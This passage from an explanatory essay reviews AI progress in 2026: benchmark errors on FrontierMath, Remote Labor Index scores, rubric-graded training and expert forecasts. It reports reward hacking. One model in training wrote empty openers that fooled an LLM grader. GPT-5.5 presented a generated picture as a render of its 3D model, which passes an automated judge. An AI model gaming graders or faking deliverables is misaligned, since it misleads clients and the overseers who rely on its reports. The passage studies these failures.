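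Neither test is perfect. In June 2026 Epoch AI found and dealt with errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, including 19 of the original 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record on the old version from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro then raised it to 38%. Some of the later jump to 98% may have come from the corrections, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

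OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped its models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The model appeared to solve one problem by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding such a paper is a legitimate research skill, though not the one the author meant to test.

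### How fast the lower score is rising

The best agent scored 2.5% when the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025. Within eight months Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. The score has doubled about every three months, but that pace can't last because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

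The odds of success are a better guide. They rose 27-fold, from about 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 7 to 10 in November 2026. At that rate, the best score would reach 90% in late summer 2027. The remaining projects may be the hardest, so this date is more a measure of the current speed than a forecast.

Better tools account for some of the increase. The Center for AI Safety gave the mid-2026 models access to more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticize each draft, because agents tend to overrate their own work. This continued until the second agent approved the draft or spending reached the limit, which was usually $50 per project but $150 for Fable 5.

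The models' success on these projects didn't depend much on how long a person would need. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly. These failures involve hearing, seeing and reacting, so poor checking during training can't be the only reason for the gap.

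Results on office work are similar. Hong and colleagues tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that require judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart that was hard to read, while a human designer drew a simple one.

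A score of 65% was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Somebody has to find the mistakes before the rest of the work is useful. But the researchers had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for employees.

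The remaining weaknesses of AI are becoming harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 close to meeting that definition. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or made-up facts. The weaknesses that remain are harder to train away automatically, because a program can catch a made-up fact more easily than a lack of taste.

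### Training on work that is hard to check

When no program can check the work, developers can have another model grade it, for example against a list of written criteria called a rubric. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might award five points for advising emergency care and two for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract four for recommending a dangerous drug. The grader only has to decide whether each criterion applies, and the total becomes the reward.

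In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about medicine and science. On a medical test with criteria written by doctors, it scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained with a grader that gave each answer only an overall mark. This is a real improvement in a subject without exact answers, but a grader with a rubric also marked the test, so the gain partly reflects that the model got better at satisfying rubrics.

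Graders can also fail badly. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues describe a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader, a much larger language model, marked these as correct. Some graders often accepted even a single colon as a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training a grader on such empty answers, though this only protects against tricks somebody has already discovered.

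More subtle tricks are harder to catch. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, which opened the files and inspected them as a client would. After calibrating it on older models, the Center tried it on two new ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. For training, the order matters more than the exact scores, since reinforcement learning usually compares attempts at the same task. If a judge overrates every attempt equally, the comparison doesn't change.

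But the judge probably doesn't overrate every attempt equally. One project asked for a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the model. A person can discover this by inspecting the 3D file, but an automated judge that can't use the software well will miss it. If such a judge supplied the rewards, training would favor fake pictures over good 3D models. The Center tested the judge only for grading, so this claim about training is an inference from how reinforcement learning works.

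Written proofs are the most encouraging case. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned from human-marked examples to grade proofs in ordinary language. A second model checked whether the faults it reported were real, which discouraged false reports. The developers then used the grading model to train a prover, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. This supports the reader who told Hilton that formal translation might not be necessary.

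It is less clear that the approach will work for business plans or essays. When an expert points out a gap in a proof, other experts usually agree that it is a fault, but people often disagree about whether an essay is dull. Grading by models therefore extends the method to work in which faults are hard to find but easy to recognize, and helps less when people can't agree on what a fault is.

### Yudkowsky, Patel, Kapoor and Erdil on the same evidence

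Yudkowsky sees the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind it should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same process might enrich it further. He adds that people could previously suspect that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem they had most often said in advance would be a sign of danger if AI solved it.

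Naming the problem in advance answers the suspicion about easy problems, but it doesn't show how much of AI research people can "definitely test". A model can test whether a program runs faster or a small network learns better, and those steps make up much of the work. It is harder to test whether a research direction is worth a year and a billion dollars, or whether a more capable model is safe.

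Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind in the same direction. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann proof, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Extrapolating from mathematics to AI research is reasonable, because much of that research involves programming and measurable results. Extending the forecast to every other field is a much larger step, and depends on researchers, human or AI, finding ways to train models on work that is hard to check.

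Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan drew a different lesson that month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

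The scores support the claim that the chasm is large, but less clearly that it is growing. In late 2025 the best scores were 19% on Tier 4 and 2.5% on freelance work. A year later they were 100% and 41.3%. The difference has grown, but the mathematics score can't rise further, while the freelance score is rising fast. The chasm is still growing only if models are improving faster on unsolved mathematics than on freelance work, and there is no common scale for comparing the two.

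The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel does. In a debate Patel hosted on November 27, after the Riemann proof, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI improving AI would lead to a system better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high chance for something so consequential within about two years, so he doesn't dismiss Yudkowsky's concern. But his median date for full automation was 2040, and he thinks automating all work will more likely take much longer than the mathematical results suggest.

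The philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason for such a delay when he spoke to Rob Wiblin in July 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. He argued that even if AI became superintelligent inside a data center, it would resemble an extremely bright graduate who had never had a job. It wouldn't know a particular company's culture, have earned anyone's trust or have lived through a recession. Pooling the experience of many copies would help, and simulations might too, but no copy can learn from events that haven't happened yet. Ord thinks this could add a delay of anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.
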